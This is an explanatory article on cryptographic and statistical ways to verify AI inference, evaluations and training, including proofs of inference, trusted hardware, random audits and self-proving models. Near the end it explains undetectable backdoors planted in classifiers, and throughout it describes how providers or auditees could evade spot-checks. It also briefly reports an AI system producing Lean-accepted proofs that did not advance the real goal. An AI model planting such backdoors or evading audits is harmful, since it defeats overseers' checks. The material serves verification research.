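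The program uses binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that ask about one variable at a time. For the earlier formula, (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3), the flowchart can start with x2. If x2 is false, the answer depends only on x1, and if x2 is true, it depends only on x3. The flowchart contains three questions, while a full table has eight rows. It also gives the formula's multilinear extension:

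(1 − x2)·x1 + x2·x3.

The value of a multilinear polynomial at the point where every variable equals 1/2 is the average of its values over all 0/1 inputs. Here the average is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and multiplying it by the eight inputs gives four, the correct count. So the verifier can check one value of the polynomial instead of a sum.

For a larger formula, the verifier starts from this value and works down through each "and" and "or" to the individual variables, using random challenges. Multiplying two polynomials can produce squares, which would raise the degree at every step. So the prover replaces x² with x, which makes no difference when x is 0 or 1, and the verifier checks each replacement. Couillard and colleagues noticed that the polynomials the prover needs correspond to stages in the ordinary construction of the diagram, so the prover only has to evaluate them at the verifier's challenges.

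The program blic also handles formulas with phrases such as "for every x there is a y", which can express whether a player has a winning strategy in a game. With a limit of ten minutes per formula, blic solved 96 of 172 such formulas. Three existing solvers each solved between 87 and 98. Running the prover took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams.

The difference in checking time was much larger. For the largest formula in a family about a domino game, blic took 25 seconds to solve it and produce its side of the proof. The prover and verifier exchanged 132 MiB, and the verifier's work took less than a second. PGBDDQ, a solver that writes a conventional proof, took 81 minutes and produced a 7.3 GiB proof, which took another 86 minutes to check. Part of this gap exists because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, while blic is written in C++.

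The chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in 800 million for the 172 formulas. That is low enough for a live verifier, and repeating the protocol lowers it further, but it would be too high for a proof file.

The method works only if the diagrams stay small. For some formulas they grow exponentially, and Couillard and colleagues excluded a competition category whose formulas have many variables because solvers based on diagrams do badly on it. They also left open whether there is an efficient protocol of this kind for modern solvers for ordinary formulas, which work differently.

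### Proving that a formula has no solutions

Those modern solvers can already give evidence that a formula has no solutions. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b).

The first two brackets imply b, because one of them requires b whether a is true or false, and this contradicts the third bracket. A list of such steps is called a resolution proof, and anyone can check it. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, note that checking a modern proof now takes less time than finding it. But the proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, and Couillard and colleagues mention examples that may be petabytes long.

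A resolution proof can also reveal secrets, such as details of a company's software. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a protocol for proving that one has a valid resolution proof without revealing it. The protocol turns each bracket into a polynomial whose roots stand for its parts. If a, not a and b are numbered 2, 3 and 5, the first two brackets become (X − 2)(X − 5) and (X − 3)(X − 5), and their consequence, b, becomes X − 5. To prove that the step is valid, the prover shows that the first polynomial divides (X − 2) times the consequence and that the second divides (X − 3) times it. Commitments hide the polynomials, and a memory check hides which earlier results each step uses. The verifier learns only the number of steps and the size of the largest bracket.

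Luo and colleagues tested the protocol on formulas from Linux drivers and Intel cryptography modules. PurduePL (2024) reports a time under 300 seconds for formulas from driver verification. Karthikeyan and colleagues ran a larger test with 510 proofs for formulas from a 2002 competition. With a 32 GB memory limit, ZKUNSAT certified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290.

Intermediate results took up most of the memory. Solvers often combine many brackets in one step, but ZKUNSAT has to split this into smaller steps that combine two each, and store every result. Karthikeyan and colleagues group the small steps into chains of 16 and store only the result of each chain. They pad shorter chains so that the length reveals nothing. This version certified 357 of the 510 proofs, with a time limit of about seven hours and a maximum of 2.1 million stored brackets.

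ZKUNSAT's verifier takes part in every step, so its work grows with the length of the resolution proof. A verifier who is allowed to see the proof would do better to check it directly. In blic, the verifier's work depends on the size of the formula, however large the diagrams become.

### General and special-purpose provers

A prover designed for one problem can be far more efficient than a zkVM. Thaler's sum-check prover added only 0.13 seconds to the time needed to multiply two 2048 × 2048 matrices. A zkVM would have to prove about 8.6 billion multiplications, each with several instructions for fetching and adding numbers. At four instructions per multiplication and 10 million instructions per second, this would take almost an hour. At the same speed, proving Qwen2.5-32B's arithmetic on 4,096 tokens would take more than a year and a half.

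*BinarySpartan* (2026) describes a prover that can prove 255,000 SHA-256 hashes per second on a MacBook without using its GPU. A simple processor needs several thousand instructions for one hash, so without a special circuit, Lattice Jolt would prove only a few hundred hashes per second on a MacBook's processor. Many zkVMs include such circuits, called precompiles, for hashing and other common operations, and use the general method for everything else.

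Some systems cover a whole family of problems. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, describes a virtual machine for checking proofs in SMT, a type of logic that extends true-or-false formulas with theories about things like numbers. The machine can handle more problems than ZKUNSAT, but it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

The two approaches also prove different claims. blic's verifier has only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong count, even if the solver has bugs. A zkVM proof would show only that the solver produced a given count. But blic required a new protocol, while a programmer can compile an existing solver for a zkVM. a16z crypto compares this to choosing between a chip built for one task and an ordinary processor, and argues that zkVMs only need to be fast enough for each use.

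### When running it again is cheaper

A single verifier who has the data and a fast enough computer should usually rerun the program. For example, if each step of the million-step simulation with ten numbers in its state needs ten instructions, running it takes 2.5 milliseconds. Proving the result correct would take about a second, and checking the proof could take as long as rerunning the simulation.

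Proofs make more sense when many people need the same result. According to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, executing an Ethereum block takes hundreds of millions of instructions. That takes about a tenth of a second on one core, which costs about 0.00014 cents if a core rents for 5 cents an hour. The 0.8-cent proof costs around 6,000 times as much, so it reduces the network's total computing costs only if more than about 6,000 computers would otherwise rerun the block. Even with fewer, the proof could be worthwhile because slow computers would no longer limit how much the network can process.

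Large one-off jobs are poorly suited to proving. The graduate student's genome analysis took 1,200 hours of computer time. Even if each rented computer had used only one core and the overhead were a factor of 400, a MacBook would need about 55 years to prove it. Running the analysis again with a second provider would cost about another $200.

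## Systems in use: showing which model answered

A customer of a closed language model can't check a reply by running the model again, because the provider keeps the weights secret. A proof of inference would solve this, but neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, according to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Other kinds of evidence take far less computation, but they rely on trusted chips, a second party that has the weights, or random checks.

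### What a proof of inference states

A proof of inference shows only that the prover knows weights matching a particular commitment, and that a particular public architecture with those weights produces this output from this input and random seed. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that the guarantee is relative to the commitment. It doesn't connect the output to any model outside the proof.

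A provider can't produce a valid proof for its reply if it sends the prompt to a cheaper model or quantizes the weights more heavily than in the committed version. If an attacker changes some tokens on the way to the customer, the text the customer sees won't match the output in the proof.

The proof shows that the committed model produces the output, but not how the provider first obtained it. If a model that needs less computation happens to give exactly the same reply, the provider can run the committed model afterwards and prove that reply. Gong and colleagues also show that committed weights can take much less work to run than the declared architecture suggests, so a valid proof isn't evidence that a model is as large as advertised. It also doesn't show that the reply is true.

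Other gaps depend on what the designers include in the statement. By default, FlashProve checks one token after a window of 1,024, so the text in the window could come from any source, including a person. A proof that covers only the model's scores has a similar weakness. A language model scores the tokens of any text it reads, so correct scores don't show that the model chose those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues make this criticism of methods that record a model's internal values, saying that such methods prove "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity".

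The proof also needs to cover where the reply ends. Without a stopping rule like Sable's, a server could cut "You can take these two drugs together unless you have kidney disease" after "together" and still prove that it computed every token it sent correctly.

Chat services also usually add hidden instructions to the input, before the customer's message. If the provider can choose these freely for each request, it can tell the model to recommend a partner's products and still produce a valid proof of the reply. The provider therefore has to commit to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, as it does in *FlashProve-Next*.

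### Linking a commitment to a named model

A commitment doesn't identify the model as, say, Llama 4 Maverick, so someone has to check that it was made from that model's weights. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment, provided it uses no secret randomness. A commitment that hides the weights does use secret randomness, which the provider would have to show to an auditor.

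An outside evaluator can link a closed model's test results to the model customers use, without seeing the weights. The lab publishes a commitment to the model's weights and proves its answers to the evaluator's test questions against it. Later, it proves its replies to customers against the same commitment, so they know the replies came from the weights the evaluator tested. Multiple-choice tests suit FlashProve because an answer can be a single token. At about nine seconds of GPU time per request, proving the answers to 5,000 questions would take 12.5 hours on one GPU.

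The lab has to publish the commitment where everyone sees the same one. Otherwise it could give the evaluator one commitment and the customers another, with valid proofs for both. Even a small update to the model changes the commitment, so the old test results no longer apply automatically.

### Proposed uses

In May 2026 the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), states that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It also quotes Anthropic's public commitment to develop a "prototype of provable inference" that would tie outputs to a specific set of weights. FlashProve appeared about five months later.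 Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress".

Customers of routing services, which pass each request to one of many models or providers, could benefit from proof of which model answered. A router can save money by choosing a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Replies can also get worse without any dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and, for weeks, caused errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. A proof that covered the choice of tokens would have exposed this bug, because even an honest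 prover can't prove that a wrong token was correct.

Сизов reports another use that Anthropic's researchers suggest. A developer might claim that a leading cybersecurity model checked a software library for vulnerabilities, or a company might claim that a model approved its business plan. A proof could confirm that the model gave that verdict on that text. But it wouldn't show how many prompts the developer or company had tried, so either could try a hundred and publish the one favourable answer with a valid proof.

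Labs could also use proofs to protect themselves. An intruder or a disloyal employee who controls an inference server can alter replies but can't produce valid proofs for the altered text. This works only if the lab checks the proofs on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

The most ambitious proposals concern limits on AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists two. Regulators could confirm that a provider's chips are serving replies, in support of rules that slow development, and they could check that the provider serves only approved models. A proof of inference can only be part of such a system, because it shows that one computation took place but doesn't rule out others. If the proven replies account for 80% of a data centre's capacity, the remaining 20% could be training a forbidden model. Even the 80% might be an overestimate, since committed weights can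 take less work to run than they appear to.

Regulators would therefore need other evidence about the rest of the capacity. Participants in the AViD workshop discussed sensors that record a data centre's power use. The sensors give a coarse picture, which may suit rival countries because it reveals fewer commercial secrets. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal based on challenges to a machine's memory, or on cryptographic proofs that the machine has erased its memory.

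### Trusted hardware

Cloud companies already use chips that can give evidence about what they are running, a process called remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, which can include the model's weights. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The customer checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. Gong and colleagues report that Nvidia offers this feature on several GPUs, including the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000, and that it slows the model modestly.

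Attestation doesn't always give customers evidence they can check themselves. In Google's Private AI Compute, according to a technical description quoted by noze, a machine receives its credentials only after its measurements match "internal reference values", so Google does the checking. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which Anthropic published with the company Pattern Labs in June 2025, describes a scheme for protecting model weights and users' data, not for showing customers which model replied.

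The evidence can be trusted only if the chip is secure and the manufacturer protects the chip's keys. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign the hash of the expected program while running a different one. The workshop summary warns that current designs offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the company under suspicion often owns the building where the chips run. It adds that these designs are usually impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

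### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can feed the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues say a model often processes tokens three to five times faster this way than when generating them. But rounding differs between GPUs and batch sizes, so an honest provider's results won't match the verifier's exactly, and the verifier has to decide how much difference is normal.

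Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the model's internal values. The provider records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, along with their positions, and compresses them into a short fingerprint. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks that they are close enough to the recorded ones. In their tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that the method's single threshold, meant to work for every model, misses small changes such as quantization, which lowers numerical precision. The two teams may have tested different changes.

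Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, uses the tokens of the reply as evidence, so it needs no fingerprint. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total. A verifier that knows the random seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose "tea", "coffee" and "soup" have scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, and the noise is −0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are 4.95, 5.0 and 2.5, so the verifier expects "coffee". If the provider returned "tea", the gap is only 0.05, which rounding could easily explain, but rounding is very unlikely to explain the gap of 2.5 for "soup".

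The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. With 300 tokens, a model quantized to 4 bits scored worse than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. The method had more trouble detecting small changes on mixed hardware, such as a slight increase in the randomness of token choices when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on two types of GPU.

Token-DiFR doesn't slow the provider down, and it leaves little room for tampering. More than 98% of the tokens match exactly, and the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives. A dishonest provider might therefore be able to choose a different token undetected in up to about ten places in a 500-token reply.

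Customers can use this method today on open models. They send prompts to the provider with randomness turned off, so no seed is needed, and replay the replies on a trusted machine. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small study of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. The public can't use the method to check a closed model, because the verifier needs the weights.

### Two provers and a referee

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed a different approach, called refereed delegation, in 2011. The verifier gives the same job to two servers and has to do some work only if their answers differ. It can then find out which server is wrong, as long as at least one is honest.

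In the million-step simulation, each server keeps a Merkle root of the state after every step. The verifier asks both for the root after step 500,000. If the roots match, the servers diverged in the second half, and otherwise they diverged in the first. After about 20 such questions, the verifier has found a single step where the servers agree on the state before it but not after it. The verifier carries out this step itself. It doesn't need the whole state, because the servers can open just the numbers that the step uses.

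Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, applies this idea to machine learning. The referee narrows the dispute to one operation in the network, such as a matrix product, and recomputes it. Honest servers must get results that match to the last bit for this to work, so Verde includes software that fixes the order of floating-point additions.

The extra computation is roughly a second run plus the hashing, far less than a proof requires. But two servers that collude can get any answer accepted. Both servers also need the weights, so a lab with a secret model would have to give them to an independent organisation. If the lab ran both servers itself, the second would provide no independent check.

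### Opening parts of a committed record

In another family of methods, the provider runs the model as usual and commits to a record of the intermediate values. The verifier then asks for a few random parts of the record and checks them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, although the evidence the provider sends is larger than zkLLM's proofs.

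Like the random checks in *FlashProve-Next*, these methods easily catch a provider that used the wrong weights throughout but will probably miss a single altered step.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a more thorough version, which its developers tested on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The provider commits to the values passed between all the layers, and a random challenge then selects some layers for a full cryptographic proof. The provider also proves the last step, from the final values to the answer. If the challenge selects eight of a model's 80 layers, a provider that compressed half of the layers more than it promised has about a 0.3% chance of escaping detection, but one that forged only a single layer has a 90% chance. Selecting fewer layers saves proving time, most of which goes into handling the weights. For the small model TinyLlama, doubling the text from 8 to 16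 tokens increased the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports 98.6 milliseconds of extra work for the provider, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM, but states that the method doesn't prove the whole inference correct. The paper also reports a test against a provider that knew how the auditor chose which layers to check. The rate of harmful misses was 10.62% with one setting and 3.98% with another, but the second setting doesn't guarantee that every layer has some minimum chance of being audited.

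Auditors can also select whole requests to check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a reference model once. For each request, it records the scores used to choose each token or sub-network and sends the customer a commitment to those scores. The record takes about a kilobyte of storage per token, and the provider can delete it after a fixed period if nobody asks for an audit. Only audited requests need further work.

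Random audits work well against a provider that cheats regularly. If it cheats on 1% of a million replies and an auditor demands proofs for 1,000 chosen at random, the chance that all 1,000 are honest is about 0.004%. If proving a reply takes 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 9% to the provider's GPU time. But a provider that cheats on a single reply has a 99.9% chance of escaping detection, unless the customer can demand a proof of that reply.

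### Test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Some customers don't want the provider to read their prompts. Cryptographers have developed ways to run a model on encrypted text. Pal, Zahran and colleagues use this secrecy to check the provider with little extra computation (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, 2026).

The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt. They come from a public list, for which a trusted party has computed the model's correct scores. The model processes the test tokens separately from the rest of the prompt, so they don't affect the reply. Since the provider can't tell which tokens are tests, it has to run the right model on all of them.

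Three test tokens added to a 100-token prompt can occupy 176,851 possible sets of positions, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. The scores also identify the model precisely. On Pal and colleagues' distance measure, honest runs with different rounding differed by at most 10.9, while a single step of further training changed the scores by at least 471.

A provider can still skip part of the work. If it ignores one random token out of the 103, it passes 97% of the time but saves only about 1% of the work. If it ignores half, it keeps all three test tokens about one time in eight.

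Running a model on encrypted text is slow. Still, for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, one version of the protocol was about 15 times faster than zkLLM, the best zero-knowledge prover Pal and colleagues knew of. Sable has since exceeded zkLLM's speed by a wider margin, though on a newer GPU and without hiding the weights. The protocol probably makes sense only for customers who want to encrypt their prompts anyway, and it assumes the model is public.

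### Is cheaper evidence enough?

| Evidence | What the verifier needs | What the verifier has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference (FlashProve) | The commitment and an ordinary processor | The cryptography and the verification software | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of a normal run |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer's public key and the expected hash | The chip, its maker and the building's security | A modest slowdown |
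| TOPLOC | The weights and a GPU | Its own copy of the model | A short fingerprint and a fast rerun |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, a GPU and the random seed | Its own copy of the model | A fast rerun and no extra work for the provider |
| Refereed delegation | Two servers with the weights | At least one of the servers | About one extra run |
| Opening a committed record | The commitment and a random challenge | That cheating affects much of the record | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
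| Test tokens | Encrypted inference and a public model | The encryption and whoever made the list | About 15 times faster than zkLLM |

Supporters of lighter methods argue that full proofs take too much computation. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the commit-and-audit protocol CommitLLM with LambdaClass, considers them too computationally demanding for real services. It also objects that providers can evade statistical fingerprinting, and presents CommitLLM as a practical compromise for open models. A single zkLLM proof takes minutes and can cover a 2,000-token reply. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of about 18 days for a reply of that length, which mistakenly multiplies the time for one proof by the number of tokens.

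Cost still matters, even at the true figure. A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat on many replies, and statistical tests are good at detecting that. In some proposed uses, the verifier already has the weights, so a cryptographic proof would add little. A lab that wants to know whether an intruder altered its replies can rerun a sample of them itself, and customers of a router that serves open models can hire someone to do the same.

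The argument for proofs is strongest when the verifier is the public and the model is closed. The public can't rerun the model, and a lab is unlikely to hand its weights to a rival so that the two can check each other. The remaining alternative is trusted hardware, which Gong and colleagues criticise because outsiders can't verify it publicly and attackers have found ways around it. The AViD summary adds that, for international agreements, evidence from chips in a data centre is unlikely to be enough on its own when the state under inspection controls the site. Anyone with a copy of a proof file can check it years later on an ordinary computer, without trusting the provider or its hardware.

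A lab could get much of this benefit by publishing a commitment to its weights, recording each request and proving only the replies that someone disputes. Gong and colleagues describe this kind of later audit as a normal use of such proofs. According to Razzaq, FlashProve handles 17.41 tokens per second on a single request, so a proof for a disputed request of 1,024 tokens would take about a minute. But the lab would have to serve the integer model from the start.

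## Analysis: from "this program ran" to "this answer is right"

Suppose someone asks a language model how many assignments satisfy (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3), and the model correctly answers "4". A proof of inference would show that a committed model produced this answer from this prompt. If the model had answered "5", the provider could have used the same software and the same amount of computation to prove that the model gave that answer. The sum-check protocol would show that the formula's polynomial adds up to 4 over its eight 0/1 inputs, and a prover who claimed 5 would almost certainly fail.

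There are other provable statements between these two, and each leaves the reader with something different to check:

| Proved statement | What the reader still needs to know before trusting the 4 |
|---|---|
| This model answered "4" | That the model counts correctly for this formula |
| This model counted correctly for 98% of a set of test formulas | That this formula isn't one of the exceptions |
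| These weights came from this training procedure and this data | That the procedure produces models that count correctly |
| This counting program outputs 4 for this formula | That the program is correct and the formula is the right one |
| This formula's polynomial adds up to 4 | That the formula is the right one |

### Scores on a test set

If a company keeps its model secret, outsiders can't check the benchmark scores it publishes. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company can prove a score. It commits to the model's weights, runs the model on a public test set and proves that each answer came from those weights. If it publishes all these proofs, anyone can work out the score, but competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the company can publish a single proof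 that all the others are valid, which reveals only the score. But this also hides patterns that outsiders might have found in the answers, such as a face-recognition system working much better for white men than for other people.

In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per answer for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, they needed 46 minutes for a single token and a 219 GB file of setup data. Sable now proves 4,096 tokens from a model about 130,000 times larger in 92.5 seconds, so model size is no longer the main obstacle.

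A bigger problem is that the company could train its model on a public test set and then give a valid proof of an excellent score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the auditor reveal the test texts only after the company has committed to its weights. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable results before the commitment. The company then proves the model's loss (how badly it predicts each next token) on the test texts. The same method can compare the loss for texts about two groups of people, or test for a suspiciously low loss on one passage, which suggests that the model has memorised it.

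Liang and colleagues report that, for 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. Verification takes less than half a second. But they timed each type of operation separately on made-up numbers and added up the times, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Also, 512 tokens is only about a page of text, and an auditor would need many such texts to learn much about a model.

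### Checking a score by sampling

Grading the answers is often the expensive part of an evaluation, especially if people have to do it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how the company can do most of the grading while the auditor checks a small part of it.

For example, a company might claim that its model answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly when the true figure is 88%. The auditor draws 10,000 random questions, asks the company to grade the model's answers, and accepts the claim if the company reports at least 89%. About 8,800 of the answers will be correct, so the company has to mark about 100 wrong answers as correct to pass. If the auditor regrades 300 randomly chosen answers, the chance of finding at least one false mark is about 95%. An auditor working alone would have to grade about 3,000 answers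 for similar reliability. If the difference were 0.2 percentage points instead of two, the auditor would have to grade 3,000 answers with the company's help and 300,000 without it.

People may disagree about whether an answer is harmful or useful, so an honest company's grades won't match the auditor's exactly. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the protocol that allows for this. If the two sides disagree about 1% of the answers, it works for differences of more than two percentage points.

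The auditor still has to collect all the questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that if the questions must come from real users, no interaction with the company can reduce the number of fresh ones the auditor needs. The auditor can avoid collecting questions by using a public generator, with its random seed taken from a lottery draw held after the company has fixed its model. The company then grades the answers once, and any number of auditors can spot-check them. But the audit's result applies to the generator's questions, which may differ from those real users ask.

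This protocol proves a claim about a whole population of questions, while South and colleagues prove that a calculation on one test set was done correctly. Couteau and colleagues argue that it is very difficult to get from a proof about one test set to a claim about the whole population. A company can make a model look better by its choice of test data, measure or settings, even when every calculation is correct.

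Even if an auditor has correctly measured a model's average accuracy at 98%, a customer with one answer can't tell whether it is among the 2% that are wrong. The customer's question may also be harder than the ones the auditor used.

### How the model was made

The proof in *zkLLMPoT* doesn't cover training, despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title. It would be equally valid if the company had copied someone else's weights. A proof of training in the stricter sense shows that a stated learning algorithm produced the weights from committed data. A company could use one to show, for example, that a particular book wasn't in the training data.

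Such a proof has to cover every training step, including the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. Liang and colleagues collected results from earlier systems. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one step for an image network with 10 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Confidential-DPproof, which also proves that training followed a privacy rule, took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters.

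Fine-tuning is easier to prove, especially with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that VeriLoRA proves one LoRA step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, so a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but long passages of the paper are about unrelated Wi-Fi sensing, so these figures deserve little weight without an independent test.

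Nobody has proved the full training of a large language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving it with existing methods would have an overhead factor of about 500,000. They propose checking random parts instead. The company training the model would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure, then publish hashes of intermediate values during training. A device on the network would independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor would later pick some steps, and the company would use a zkVM to prove that randomly chosen values from those steps are correct.

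Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because the GPUs would have to produce exactly repeatable results. The proofs would cost extra. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both common in current systems. Like other random checks, it would probably miss a company that tampered with only a few steps.

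Proofs of training would be useful for enforcing rules about data or computing power. But they give a customer very little evidence that an answer is right, because a model can learn mistakes from its training data even if the company follows the stated procedure exactly.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A model can also contain deliberate flaws. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

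Their first method works for any classifier, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. A loan application contains digits that hardly matter, such as the cents in each amount. The backdoored model approves the loan if these digits form a valid digital signature of the rest of the application. Anyone with the secret signing key can adjust the cents in an application to get it approved. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the original and backdoored models treat differently.

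A bank that uses the backdoored model can prove that it ran the model correctly on every application, including the doctored ones. It can also prove a good score on the auditor's questions, because none of them will contain a valid signature.

An expert with access to the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second method avoids this risk for some simple models whose training begins with random numbers. A dishonest trainer picks these numbers in a special way and then follows the normal training algorithm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

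A proof of training could rule out the first kind of backdoor, since a normal training procedure doesn't add a signature check. It could rule out the second kind only if it also showed that the trainer had no control over the random numbers, for example because they came from a public lottery. But neither precaution would help if the trainer had hidden a cruder backdoor in the training data.

### Putting the definition of a right answer inside the proof

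The simplest way to avoid these problems is to leave the model out of the statement being proved. A short program can go through all eight assignments, test both brackets and count the successes, and a zkVM can prove that this program outputs 4. This still proves only that a program ran, but anyone who has read the program and agrees that it counts correctly can conclude that the count is 4. It doesn't matter whether the original answer came from an honest model, a backdoored one or a guess.

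For a formula with 300 variables, this program would never finish. The prover would need a faster program, which would probably be longer and harder to check by reading. The prover could instead use a protocol designed for counting, as blic does.

If an answer has a natural certificate, the prover can run the checker inside the proof. The proof then shows that the prover knows a certificate that the checker accepts for this answer. This lets the prover keep the certificate secret, as in ZKUNSAT, or spare others the work of checking a very long one. For example, a proof written in Lean may be millions of lines long. In principle, a zkVM could prove once that Lean accepts it, and everyone else could check that much shorter proof. But the overhead is high, and at a factor of 400, a check that normally takes an hour would take over two weeks to prove.

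Running the definition inside the proof reduces the number of things people have to trust, but several remain:

- The input has to be right. If someone copies the second bracket as (x2 or x3), leaving out the "not", the formula has five satisfying assignments, and an honest prover can prove that the count is 5.
- The specification has to describe what people want. A program that checks whether a list is in order would accept an empty list, even if the task was to sort a thousand names.
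- The program has to match the specification, and the compiler has to translate it correctly.

The proof can include a check that a bank or a laboratory digitally signed the input data. The reader then has to trust the signer instead of the prover, who could otherwise have invented the data.

Formal mathematics shows how easily a specification can go wrong. Mickus and Petkevičius give the example of the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for all nonnegative numbers a and b. If an AI system writes "at least 1" instead of "at least 0" in the Lean version, Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem will no longer cover a = 0.5. They also describe a session in which the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 21 theorems that Lean accepted, none of which brought it closer to the actual goal.

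If the specification is right, the source of a proof stops mattering. In the multiplication project that Mickus and Petkevičius audited, the three results whose Lean statements fully matched the intended claims all came from OpenAI. A mathematician who trusts Lean and has read the statements doesn't need to know which model produced the proofs or how it was trained. (Mickus and Petkevičius relied on the project's own record that Lean had accepted the proofs, and didn't run Lean again themselves.)

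### Models that prove their own answers

This requires finding the certificate, and in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train the model to do so. A Self-Proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is an ordinary program, written by people for one kind of problem and proved to be sound, so it rejects wrong answers with high probability, whichever model produced them. Training affects only how often the model can prove its correct answers.

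Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove this, the model supplies two more numbers, −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that

84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, it would need two whole numbers that make the left side equal 3, but none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 6. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer.

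They trained small models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

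In the reinforcement learning stage, the model tried to write its own proofs, and training strengthened whatever had led to accepted proofs. This needed no example proofs but took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The best method showed the model the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two extra numbers. The models also proved many answers for which the algorithm needs more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

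The model trained only on answers was right most often, but its users could not tell which two answers in a thousand were wrong. The last model in the table produces an accepted proof 96% of the time, and users can rely on every answer that comes with one. In the remaining 4% of cases, users have to find the answer another way, although well over half of the model's answers in those cases are correct.

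This is a very easy test case, because greatest common divisors have short natural certificates and ordinary software computes both the answer and the certificate almost instantly. Each model also handles only one kind of problem. Amit and colleagues suggest extending the method to a single model that can convince many different verifiers.

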